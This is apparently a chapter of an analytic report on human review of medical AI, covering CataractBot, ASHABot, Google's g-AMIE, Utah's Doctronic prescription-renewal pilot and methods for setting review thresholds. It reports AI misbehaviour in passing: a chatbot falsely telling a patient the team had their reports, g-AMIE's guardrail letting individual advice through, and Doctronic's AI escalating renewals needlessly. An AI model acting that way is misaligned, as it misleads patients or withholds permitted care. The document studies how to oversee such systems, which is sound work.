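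The reply arrives after about nine seconds, with a question mark to show that nobody has verified it. The patient's surgeon receives the question and reply at the same time, and the bot asks whether the answer is accurate and complete. If the surgeon taps "Yes", the question mark turns into a green tick. If the surgeon taps "No", a red cross appears and the bot tells the patient to wait for a correction. The surgeon types a few rough words, and GPT-4 combines them with the first reply into a new message, which arrives with a green tick. Patient coordinators, who arrange surgery dates and paperwork, check replies to logistical questions in the same way.

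To save time, CataractBot doesn't show the surgeon the combined message, so the tick can appear on text that no doctor has read. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, looked at 60 of these messages and found that GPT-4 had included the correction properly in all of them.

If the surgeon hasn't responded after three hours, the software also sends the question to a second doctor. After six hours it reminds both, and three times a day it sends them a list of every question that has waited more than six hours. The handover has a named recipient and a deadline, as an NHS 111 referral does, but missing the deadline only leads to another message.

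The developers considered showing patients only verified replies. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews before the launch with four eye doctors and two coordinators, who thought patients would keep ringing the hospital or search online if they had to wait. The doctors often see about 50 patients a day and perform about ten operations, so the wait could be long. Holding every reply until a doctor approved it, as some other medical systems do, would have removed the main reason to ask a chatbot.

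### What happened to 1,797 replies

The main study ran for 24 weeks, from December 2023 to May 2024. The hospital signed up 550 people, of whom 318 sent at least one message. They sent 1,992 messages in all, including 195 of small talk. Five doctors and two coordinators had to check the replies to the rest:

| Bot's reply | Sent | Confirmed | Rejected | Never checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a medical question | 1,150 | 1,033 | 112 | 5 |
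| "I don't know" to a medical question | 118 | 32 | 83 | 3 |
| Answer to a logistical question | 406 | 266 | 62 | 78 |
| "I don't know" to a logistical question | 123 | 16 | 62 | 45 |

The bot said "I don't know" to 9.30% of medical questions and 23.25% of logistical ones. The experts rejected 17.75% of all replies. They confirmed 75.96% according to the 2024 paper, but the counts in that paper give 75.0%. The later journal article, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), also gives 75.0%.

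The bot's coverage was therefore 87%. Selective risk among the answers an expert checked was about 12%, by a strict standard that counted incomplete answers as wrong. About three quarters of the corrections added information. Factual corrections were much rarer and often reflected one doctor's preference. The researchers found invented content in only five replies. One patient typed "Reports?" and the bot answered that the surgical team already had the test reports, although it had no access to anyone's records. A patient who believed this might not bring a report the surgeon needed.

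The published accuracy figures, 84.5% for medical questions and 69.5% for logistical ones, leave out the replies that nobody checked. Counting those replies as unconfirmed barely changes the medical figure but lowers the logistical one to 53%.

The experts also confirmed 48 of the "I don't know" messages as accurate and complete. Some of these may have been sensible replies to garbled questions, but the users still got a green tick and no answer. Nobody checked another 48. So a person replied to at most 145 (60%) of the 241 questions that the bot couldn't answer. Some of those replies were questions to the patient, such as a request for their hospital patient number. But the bot couldn't handle a conversation over several turns, so patients who sent the number got "I don't know" again.

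### Three hours' wait for twenty seconds' work

On average, experts took 160 minutes to verify a reply. When they rejected one, the rejection took 163 minutes and writing the correction took less than two more. Users could therefore have acted on any of the 174 rejected answers for nearly three hours on average, with a question mark as the only warning. In the pilot, a relative who had asked about eye drops pointed out that the patient needed a drop every two hours, so a slower reply was useless. Some users checked urgent answers on Google while they waited.

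Checking and correcting answers took the doctors little time. In the pilot, one doctor said each answer took 15 to 20 seconds. At 20 seconds each, checking all 1,797 replies would take ten hours, and writing the 301 corrections would take about eight more. Seven people shared those 18 hours over 24 weeks. Checks were delayed because doctors were in surgery or with patients, and didn't want patients to see them using their phones. In the pilot, they replied most often at lunch and after four in the afternoon. Giving one doctor five minutes every hour to clear the list would probably shorten the delay more than adding a third or fourth doctor with the same routine.

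### The questions that nobody answered

The experts left 25.14% of logistical questions unresolved, but only 1.26% of medical ones. These figures include 18 replies that an expert marked as wrong but never corrected, which the table lists as rejected. Sachdeva and colleagues trace most of the neglect to the day before surgery, when users sent 38% of their logistical questions.

The hospital was supposed to phone that day to confirm when the patient should arrive. Relatives who hadn't yet had the call asked the bot instead. The developers hadn't connected it to the hospital's scheduling system, because they worried that a language model might leak personal details, so the bot replied that it didn't know. Under every reply it suggested three more questions, which GPT-4 generated without a check on whether the hospital's documents contained the answers. One relative asked when to come to the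 hospital and then tapped nine suggestions in a row, including one for the phone number of the inpatient department. Each tap gave the coordinators another reply to check. The bot sent users a reminder at four in the afternoon on the day before surgery, which probably brought in more questions just as staff were finishing work.

Coordinators also had less reason to answer these questions, because telling one family to come at eight doesn't help the bot answer the next family. When a doctor explains how long to avoid oily food, the hospital can store the answer, and the bot may get the next such question right. Doctors also got questions whose answers couldn't be reused, but far fewer.

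A current model would handle some of the other causes of "I don't know" better than GPT-4, such as unclear questions and badly transcribed voice messages (27% of voice messages got that reply). But no model can know when a patient's surgery is unless the hospital gives it access to the schedule. Without that access, the bot could send a fixed reply explaining that the hospital phones every family the day before surgery, with a number to ring if nobody has called by six. This reply needs no checking, so the coordinators would have more time for questions that only they can answer.

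Asking more people to help isn't necessarily a solution. ASHABot, which runs on the same software, answers questions from community health workers in Rajasthan. It sends only the questions it can't answer to the nurse-midwives who supervise these workers, and it passes on an answer only after at least three of them have sent relevant replies. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) followed 20 health workers and 15 nurse-midwives for 107 days. The bot couldn't answer 264 questions. It sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests, about 26 per question, and they agreed to look at 1,491. Only 19 questions got a consensus answer, which took 59 hours on average. By then, the health workers had usually found the answer elsewhere.

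The two groups aren't directly comparable. The nurse-midwives had less training than the surgeons, got only the hardest questions, and worried about the extra work and about being held responsible for their answers. But a surgeon at Sankara knows that a question comes from their own patient, while a nurse-midwife who ignores a request can assume that one of the other 14 will reply. Jain's slides, *DILBot*, describe a later version of ASHABot that asks ten nurse-midwives at first, adds ten more each hour until it has asked 30, and stops after four hours.

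### How the threshold should move as a queue grows

In the three-cost rule, the cost of handing over to a person includes D, the cost of delay. So far D has been fixed for a given time of day, but it also depends on how many questions are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for a system that must either send the model's answer or add the question to an expert's queue. It proves that this policy still uses a threshold, as Chow's rule does, but the threshold depends on the length of the queue.

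The calculation is simplest for the last question before the system closes, when nobody else will join the queue. Let b be the number of questions already waiting, μ the probability that the expert deals with one in any given hour, T the cost of the expert's time and H the cost of keeping one question waiting for an hour. The expected wait for a new question is (b + 1)/μ − 1 hours, and the model should answer if

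p ≥ 1 − [T + H × ((b + 1)/μ − 1)] / W,

where p is the probability that its answer is right and W is the cost of a wrong one. This is the rule p ≥ 1 − B/W from the clinic example, except that the cost of the alternative, B, now grows with the queue.

Suppose T is 1, an hour's wait counts as a loss of 0.5, and a busy doctor gets to a question in half of all hours. The table gives the threshold for an ordinary question, where a wrong answer counts as a loss of 20, and for a possible eye infection, where the loss is 200.

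| Already waiting | Expected wait | Threshold, ordinary question | Threshold, possible infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 92.5% | 99.25% |
| 4 | 9 hours | 72.5% | 97.25% |
| 10 | 21 hours | 42.5% | 94.25% |

If the model has an 80% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly, the question should go to the doctor when the queue is empty and to the model when four questions are waiting. For a possible infection, the chance of a correct answer above which the model should reply hardly changes as the queue grows, so the doctor's time goes to the questions where a mistake would do the most harm. Both thresholds should generally be lower still earlier in the day, because each question that joins the queue also delays later ones.

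These thresholds are based on the assumption that questions about a possible infection wait in the same queue as all other questions. A patient whose eye may be infected shouldn't wait nine hours, and changing the thresholds can't solve that problem. The hospital should put such questions at the front of the queue, or have the bot tell the patient to come in at once. Saketos and colleagues let the clinic decide the order of review.

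The rule also does little for the families who asked when to come for surgery. The bot had almost no chance of guessing the time, so it should keep handing the question over until the queue is very long. In this example, once 19 questions are waiting, the threshold falls below zero and under the formula the bot should send even a guess, which a hospital would not do. This happens because the formula allows only the model's answer or the expert, and leaves out a fixed reply with a phone number.

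To apply the rule, the system needs an estimate of how often the model is right, which it has to build while running. Only expert reviews show whether an answer was right. If the estimate for one kind of answer is too high early on, the system stops sending those questions for review and the estimate is never corrected. The method that Saketos and colleagues propose therefore starts with a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, so it hands over more questions at first and fewer as the reviews come in.

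They simulated this on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, measuring confidence by the agreement among 20 answers from small models. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method.

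CataractBot mostly avoids this learning problem because doctors check almost every medical reply, including those the bot gave with apparent confidence. ASHABot still has the problem because the nurse-midwives see only the questions it failed to answer, so their replies can't be used to find errors in the answers it gave.

Two of the model's assumptions fit the eye hospital badly. The first is that experts are always right, but the surgeons sometimes disagreed with each other. The second is that experts are equally likely to be free at any hour, but these doctors mostly replied during breaks and at the end of the day. A question sent at half past twelve might wait half an hour even with ten others ahead of it, while one sent at five might wait until morning even with none ahead. A hospital that used the rule would have to estimate the delay from the time of day as well as the length of the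 queue.

### How corrections entered the curated base

Every evening at eight, the software emailed a spreadsheet of questions and corrected answers to a senior surgeon, who decided which ones to store and edited them if necessary. At three in the morning, the software added the approved answers to a file that GPT-4 was told to prefer over the other documents. During the 24 weeks, the surgeon approved 205 of 290 answers and edited about half of those. Some edits made an answer more general, for example by removing a date or a staff member's name.

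The share of replies that experts confirmed rose from 65.60% in the first four weeks to 84.62% in the last four, and the share of "I don't know" replies fell by almost eight percentage points. The fall in "I don't know" replies is good evidence that the larger knowledge base filled gaps, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The rise in confirmed replies is harder to interpret, because the study had no control group and nobody independently marked the early and late answers by the same standard. The answers may have improved, but the doctors may also have become less strict. One doctor said in the pilot that the answers did get better over time and that "I am mostly just saying yes", which could reflect better answers or less careful reading. The hospital could have tested whether doctors were still reading carefully by adding a few known errors to the replies they had to check.

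The doctors' workload fell less than one would expect from the figures. They wrote fewer corrections but still had to open every reply, including answers they had already approved for other patients.

Reviewing Tessa's script worked well because a corrected line stayed corrected. CataractBot also stores corrections, but a mistake that a doctor approves stays too, until someone notices it. In the pilot, the senior surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the bot gave it to three people before anyone fixed it.

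Disagreements among doctors were harder to fix. The bot told a patient to wait ten days after surgery before washing their hair, and a surgeon confirmed this. Another surgeon changed it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added that to the knowledge base as well. The bot then sometimes gave ten days, sometimes two weeks and sometimes "10–14 days", and each surgeon kept correcting it to the figure they preferred. The surgeons disagreed on other advice too. One told a patient to wait a month before using a sewing machine, and the senior surgeon changed this to about three weeks before storing it.

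These contradictions wasted the doctors' time and limited the confirmation rate. If half of the surgeons prefer ten days and half prefer two weeks, one answer can't satisfy more than half of them. A patient who asks twice and gets two different answers, both with a green tick, also has reason to doubt the tick, even if the difference doesn't matter medically.

Jain's slides list several remedies, such as having a language model rewrite the old passage when a correction arrives, or dating each correction so that the newest takes precedence. Dating works well when a phone number changes, but when surgeons disagree it favours whoever wrote last. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate section of the knowledge base, or writing a standard answer with a blank for each doctor to fill in. Either suits this hospital, because every patient has a named surgeon whom the software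 can identify. The second doctor, who steps in after three hours, would then have to check the reply against the surgeon's preference instead of their own.

### Later deployments and answers approved in advance

The 2024 figures come from a small trial, and the platform has grown since. Jain's slides show more than 7,500 questions at three Sankara hospitals, in Bangalore, Hyderabad and Jaipur, with experts confirming over 90% of the answers. In a later talk, *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, Ho and Jain give totals of more than 3,000 patients, 10,000 questions and 20 doctors, and say that more than 11,000 community health workers have used ASHABot. Microsoft Research's project page *HealthBots* (2023, updated May 2026) lists two newer versions, one for cancer patients and one for people with diabetic eye disease.

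The 90% figure is encouraging, but it can't be compared directly with the 75% from the first trial. The slides don't show whether the 90% figure includes unchecked replies or "I don't know" messages, which together made up about 18% of the replies in 2024.

The biggest change is that the bot can now send a true curated answer. When a new question resembles an earlier one, the bot shows the patient the answer a doctor approved for the earlier question and asks whether this is what they wanted to know. According to Jain's slides, the software first removes personal details from approved answers and checks that each would apply to other patients. It then writes other versions of the original question and checks that the answer suits each one. When a patient asks a question, the software retrieves the 20 most similar stored questions, ranks them, and checks whether the stored answer is suitable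 and complete.

Like SafeCache, this method uses similarity only to find candidates and then judges the answer itself. It also saves doctors from approving the same advice repeatedly, as the first version required. But the final question to the patient is a weak safeguard. A woman who asks when she can wash her hair can tell whether the answer is about washing hair, but not whether a complication in her own operation means she should wait longer, and her surgeon may no longer see the exchange. The developers haven't published how often patients accept a stored answer that doesn't suit them. The hospital could measure this by sending surgeons a random sample of the matches, which would take about twenty seconds each to check.

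## Doctors who approve AI advice: Google's g-AMIE and Utah's prescription renewals

CataractBot's patients read an answer and learned hours later whether a doctor agreed with it. In two other projects, a doctor checks the AI's work before it takes effect. Google's research system g-AMIE interviews a patient and drafts a diagnosis and a treatment plan, which a physician must approve before the patient sees them. In Utah, an AI from the company Doctronic decides whether to renew a prescription, and a physician checks the decision before it reaches the pharmacy. Google's design keeps this check permanently, while Utah plans to remove most of it in stages. Both projects depend heavily on how many mistakes doctors catch when they only have to approve finished work.

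### An interviewer that may not give advice

AMIE is a Google system for diagnostic conversations. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a version with guardrails, g-AMIE, which questions the patient in a text chat but must not give *individualised medical advice*. They define this as a diagnosis of the particular patient or a recommendation tailored to them, such as a drug, a test or a change of diet. g-AMIE leaves all such advice to a physician, however confident it is, so it doesn't have to learn when to defer and nobody has to set a threshold.

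The model interviews the patient in three phases. It first collects the patient's symptoms and medical history. It then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions that help to tell them apart. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, asks for corrections and explains that a physician will read the conversation.

Worried patients will ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may answer. A second component, the guardrail, therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice, up to three times. Its instructions define such advice in detail and give many examples, which the team refined using conversations that medical students had labelled.

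After the interview, g-AMIE writes a *SOAP note*, which has a standard format with four parts: what the patient reports, measurements, the likely diagnosis and the plan. It writes the factual parts first and bases the diagnosis and plan on them. Then it drafts a message to the patient.

The physician reviews all this on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the team designed with help from ten outpatient physicians. It shows the conversation, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the draft, and then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The physician can also check the note against the patient's own words in the conversation, but won't find answers there to questions that g-AMIE didn't ask.

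### Sixty invented patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor played the same scenario three times: with g-AMIE, with one of 20 early-career physicians, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a physician's supervision. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to interview the patient without giving advice and write a note and a message. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the notes and messages in the cockpit without knowing who had written them. Nineteen independent physicians then rated the interviews, the notes and the reviewers' decisions.

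| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The guardrail failed in 6 of the 60 interviews, usually once in each. With so few interviews, the true failure rate could be from about 4% to 21%. That rate is high for a system meant to leave advice to a licensed physician. However, the scenarios told the actors to ask about their diagnosis, and g-AMIE used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model.

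g-AMIE also asked about more warning signs than the clinicians did, 64% of those on the examiners' list compared with 40% and 52%. It still missed more than a third of them, and a reviewer who reads only the finished conversation has to notice what is missing. Its treatment plans were weaker than its diagnoses, covering only 38.5% of the recommended next steps. The clinicians' plans covered 33% to 34%.

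The physicians normally explain their thinking as they go, so they had to interview in an unfamiliar way. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians. The study's results are stronger evidence that g-AMIE can prepare a case for review than that it outperforms a doctor.

Reviewing one of g-AMIE's cases took about 60% of the time that physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. But physicians consult more slowly when typing, so review may save less time compared with an ordinary appointment or a phone call.

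### When the reviewer makes the draft worse

The independent raters found that the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Edits improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10, so reviewers apparently have more to add when the draft is weak.

The raters judged the reviewer's final decision favourably in only half of g-AMIE's cases, although the reviewers had sent the message in 56 of the 60. Their most common complaint was that the reviewer hadn't edited the note properly. The raters thought there was too little information to decide in only four cases.

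So the reviewers left in faults that other physicians noticed, and sometimes added new ones. But physicians disagree with each other, as the surgeons at the eye hospital did about washing hair, so some of these faults are matters of opinion. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers have to put known errors in the drafts.

### Drafts with planted errors

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) reports a study in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 messages from invented patients in a simulated records system. Each message came with an AI draft, and four of the drafts contained errors that could harm a patient. Only one physician dealt with all four. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts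 unedited. In many other cases, they must have edited the draft but left the error in.

The study was small, and the physicians knew that no real patient would read their replies. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which should have made the physicians suspicious. If only one draft in a hundred were wrong, they would probably find it even harder to stay alert.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Training doesn't seem to remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Two groups worked through the same six written cases with advice from a language model. The group that got correct advice throughout scored 85%, and the group that got wrong advice on three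 of the cases scored 73%. The comparison doesn't show how either group would have done without advice, so part of the gap may come from losing useful help rather than from being misled.

The effect on patients depends on how good the drafts are. Let e be the share of drafts with an error, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and d the share of good drafts that the reviewer spoils. Then

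share of final messages with an error = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × d.

If reviewers correct a third of the wrong drafts (c), as in Biro's study, and introduce errors into 2% of the good ones (d), review reduces an error rate of 10% to 8.5% but raises one of 3% to 3.9%. The break-even error rate is d/(c + d), or 5.7% in this example. Below that, the clinic would do better to send the drafts unread, unless the reviewers mostly catch dangerous errors and mostly introduce harmless ones. Review can therefore become harmful as models improve, and a clinic can't tell when this happens unless it measures c and d.

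The three-cost rule has the same gap. It uses h, the probability that the person gets the answer right, but a physician who is right 95% of the time working from scratch may do much worse when correcting a persuasive draft. So a clinic has to measure h under the conditions its staff will work in.

One remedy is to make the reviewer think before seeing the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of doing this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced over-trust more than explaining the AI's reasoning did, but people most disliked the designs that worked best. For physicians, deciding first would also use up much of the time the draft was meant to save. A clinic could require it only for high-risk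 cases and a random sample of the rest.

A cheaper method is for the clinic to add a known error to one draft in 50 and stop that message before it is sent. The clinic then learns how many of these errors each reviewer catches, and the reviewers know that any draft might contain one.

### What Doctronic's AI may renew

State and federal laws don't normally allow an AI to handle prescriptions. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived its requirements for Doctronic, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. The terms of Utah's agreement with Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft" in the title, both sides signed it in October 2025. Doctronic's service opened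 to patients in January 2026.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines, for a more recent prescription. The AI then asks what the drug is for and whether it's working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

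The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and tablets for diabetes and high blood pressure. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI office explains that the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion isn't strict, since the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The memorandum notes that kidney tests are relevant to prescribing metformin, and doctors normally use blood tests to adjust the dose of levothyroxine.

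The AI must escalate a case to a physician if it falls outside guidelines, is clinically complex, suggests that the drug is causing complications or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it back to a physician. These last two triggers don't depend on the AI recognising its own mistake. The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't give their values.

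The physicians' review shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Medical Economics (2026) reported that the 250 reviews applied to each class of drug, but the signed agreement sets a single total of 250 patients for the whole list. The list has nine classes, so a count by class would require 2,250 reviews. Phase one instead requires an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots, and if patients were spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the first 250 would be taking one of them.

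Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, whereas the agreement calls for review of every case. In April 2026 the state still described phase two as requiring a clinician's review soon after each prescription.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all in phase one. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician looked at the case.

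The reported 97% is the share of recommended renewals that either the first or the second physician found appropriate, not the share that both approved. In 69% of the escalated cases, the physician agreed that the AI was right not to renew. In the other 31%, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious.

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Share of that group | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
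| Renew | First physician agreed | 91% | 65.5% |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 6% | 4.3% |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 3% | 2.2% |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 69% | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Too cautious | 31% | 8.7% |

The last two rows apply the 69% to all escalated cases. But Fierce Healthcare links that figure to "clinical escalations", so it may leave out cases the AI passed on for technical reasons.

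There were about four needless escalations for every renewal that neither physician accepted. It is better to err in this direction, as in trauma care, because a needless escalation takes a few minutes of a physician's time. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more. But with a lower threshold, the AI would probably also approve some of the 19.3% of cases that it was right to escalate. The phase one results would also no longer apply to the system in use.

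The 97% figure favors the AI because the second physician saw only the cases to which the first had objected. The second review could therefore reverse an objection but not an approval. If second physicians had also read a sample of the approved renewals, they would probably have objected to some. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That comparison is convincing only if pairs of physicians judged ordinary cases as well as disputed ones.

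Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals with the AI's recommendation in front of them. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so a question it didn't ask could mislead both. If they missed two thirds of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's study did, the 3% of renewals that neither accepted would imply a true error rate of about 9%. Checking a renewal is a different task from checking a letter, so the real figure could be much lower, but an agreement rate alone can't rule out 9%.

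The state's letters, memorandum and slides also don't give the number of cases, which Fierce Healthcare calls small. Since phase one covers 250 patients, there were probably a few hundred cases at most. If there were 200 cases and the AI recommended renewal in 144 of them, the 95% interval around 91% agreement would run from about 85% to 95%. With 50 cases, it would run from about 78% to 98%.

The early safety results were good but limited. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as none, minor or minor to moderate. An outside team had found vulnerabilities when users tried to trick the system, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

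### The medical board objects

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live. Its members argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, check for side effects and interactions, and ask whether the drug is still the right one, so renewing a prescription isn't clerical work. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

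The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It added that the state received monthly reports and could cancel the pilot at any time.

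This answers the call for an immediate suspension fairly well, as long as the physicians' check works. It is less relevant to phases two and three, where the board's argument is stronger. The officials also objected that the 11 members who signed the letter had acted outside a public meeting. The board then ratified the letter unanimously at its next public meeting, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for May. The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group.

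*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards but criticises the limited evidence before launch and the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI chose the same main diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases. The study tested diagnosis rather than renewals, and two of the company's founders co-wrote it. Utah has since answered part of the criticism by publishing results and starting an independent review.

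The AI also lacks information that a patient's usual doctor has. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but not that the patient's kidneys have been getting worse. In its memorandum, the AI office considered requiring access to the patient's full health record. It decided instead that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record the reason if they refuse both. It argued that requiring full records would exclude people without a regular doctor (about 22% of Utah's adults, by one estimate), and that pharmacists and busy clinics often renew drugs with no more information.

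That is a reasonable defence, since missing doses can be dangerous too. But by the memorandum's own account, a full record matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. The pilot also doesn't alert the patient's usual doctor. Matt Pavelle, another founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that it's up to patients to tell their doctors, though the renewal appears in Surescripts.

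The office proposed stricter rules for the riskiest drugs. It recommended taking flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, off the list. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all prevent clots, the AI should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting painkillers and planned operations, and refer the case to a physician if any answer is yes. Patients taking these drugs should also see a physician after about 90 days. Such rules don't depend on the AI's confidence, so they still work when it is confidently wrong. The state later reported removing one drug, which is consistent with Fierce Healthcare's count of 191.

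It's less clear who is responsible for a mistake. In Google's design, the physician who approves the message is responsible for it. In Utah, the licensing division agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI issued. The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The AI office asked the company to delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals.

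Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed it among the state's current pilots on 9 October. The agreement ran until 24 October 2026 and allowed one extension of up to a year. As of December, neither the state nor Doctronic seems to have announced an extension or a move to phase two. Utah has also approved other pilots. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes one of them, a one-year trial in which an AI examines people with mild to moderate acne and prescribes without direct human oversight. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the latest pilots have outside evaluators.

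### What could justify less review

Utah's agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required thresholds. The state has said the company must show "consistent safety" before phase two, without specifying what rate of agreement or harm would meet that standard.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a more exact procedure in *READY or Not*. READY, developed at the company Scale AI, tests an AI together with a rule for when a person checks its work. The organisation first defines a successful case and sets the share of cases that must succeed. It then tries different review rules on one set of cases and picks the cheapest rule that reaches the target. Finally, it freezes that rule and tests it on new cases, because a rule that looks best on the cases used to choose it has probably benefited from luck.

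The researchers tested the review rule on 750 audits of patient records. For each audit, the AI gave a verdict and a confidence, and the rule decided which verdicts went to a clinician. In one audit, the AI had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Two of the 16 systems were about equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. That is 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 audits, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes.

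Those review rates look high for a gain of three or four percentage points. Perfect reviewers could raise GPT-5.4's accuracy to about 83% by checking a random 39% of its verdicts. So the calculation must already allow for reviewers' mistakes, leave a margin for chance or apply the target only to unreviewed verdicts. A clinic that copies the method should decide which of these it intends, and would need a target far higher than 76%.

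Utah could use much of this procedure now. Physicians checked every renewal in phase one, so the state can use those cases to test a lighter rule, such as reviewing only clot-preventing drugs and patients who take more than five medicines, and count the bad renewals that the rule would have missed. The count will be accurate only if the physicians judged the renewals correctly, so independent physicians who have the full health record and don't know what the AI recommended would have to judge at least a sample of the cases again.

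The number of patients limits what the phases can show. If none of the first 250 patients received a harmful renewal, the true rate could still be 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without harm, it could be 0.24%, or about one in 400. That might be acceptable for a hay fever drug like cetirizine. But if only about 33 of those patients took a drug that prevents clots, the rate for that group could still be almost 9%. Reducing review one drug class at a time, starting with those where mistakes do the least harm, would make more sense than moving the whole list to the next phase at once.

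Phase three would also be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and five of them are harmful. On average, a 10% sample would contain one of these every two months, and a 5% sample one every four months. If reviewers notice only a third of the errors they read, they would find one every six months with the larger sample, after about 30 harmful renewals, and one a year with the smaller, after about 60. The physicians would find problems sooner, with no extra work, if more of the sample came from risky drugs and from cases that the AI nearly escalated.

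## ChatGPT Health and the decision to send someone to emergency care

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Its language model writes each answer and decides whether to tell the user to go to hospital, with no nurse to hand over to. Nobody checks its answers, whereas in Utah a physician reads each of the AI's prescription renewals before it reaches the pharmacy. Only the user could catch a mistake, but users ask because they don't know how serious their symptoms are.

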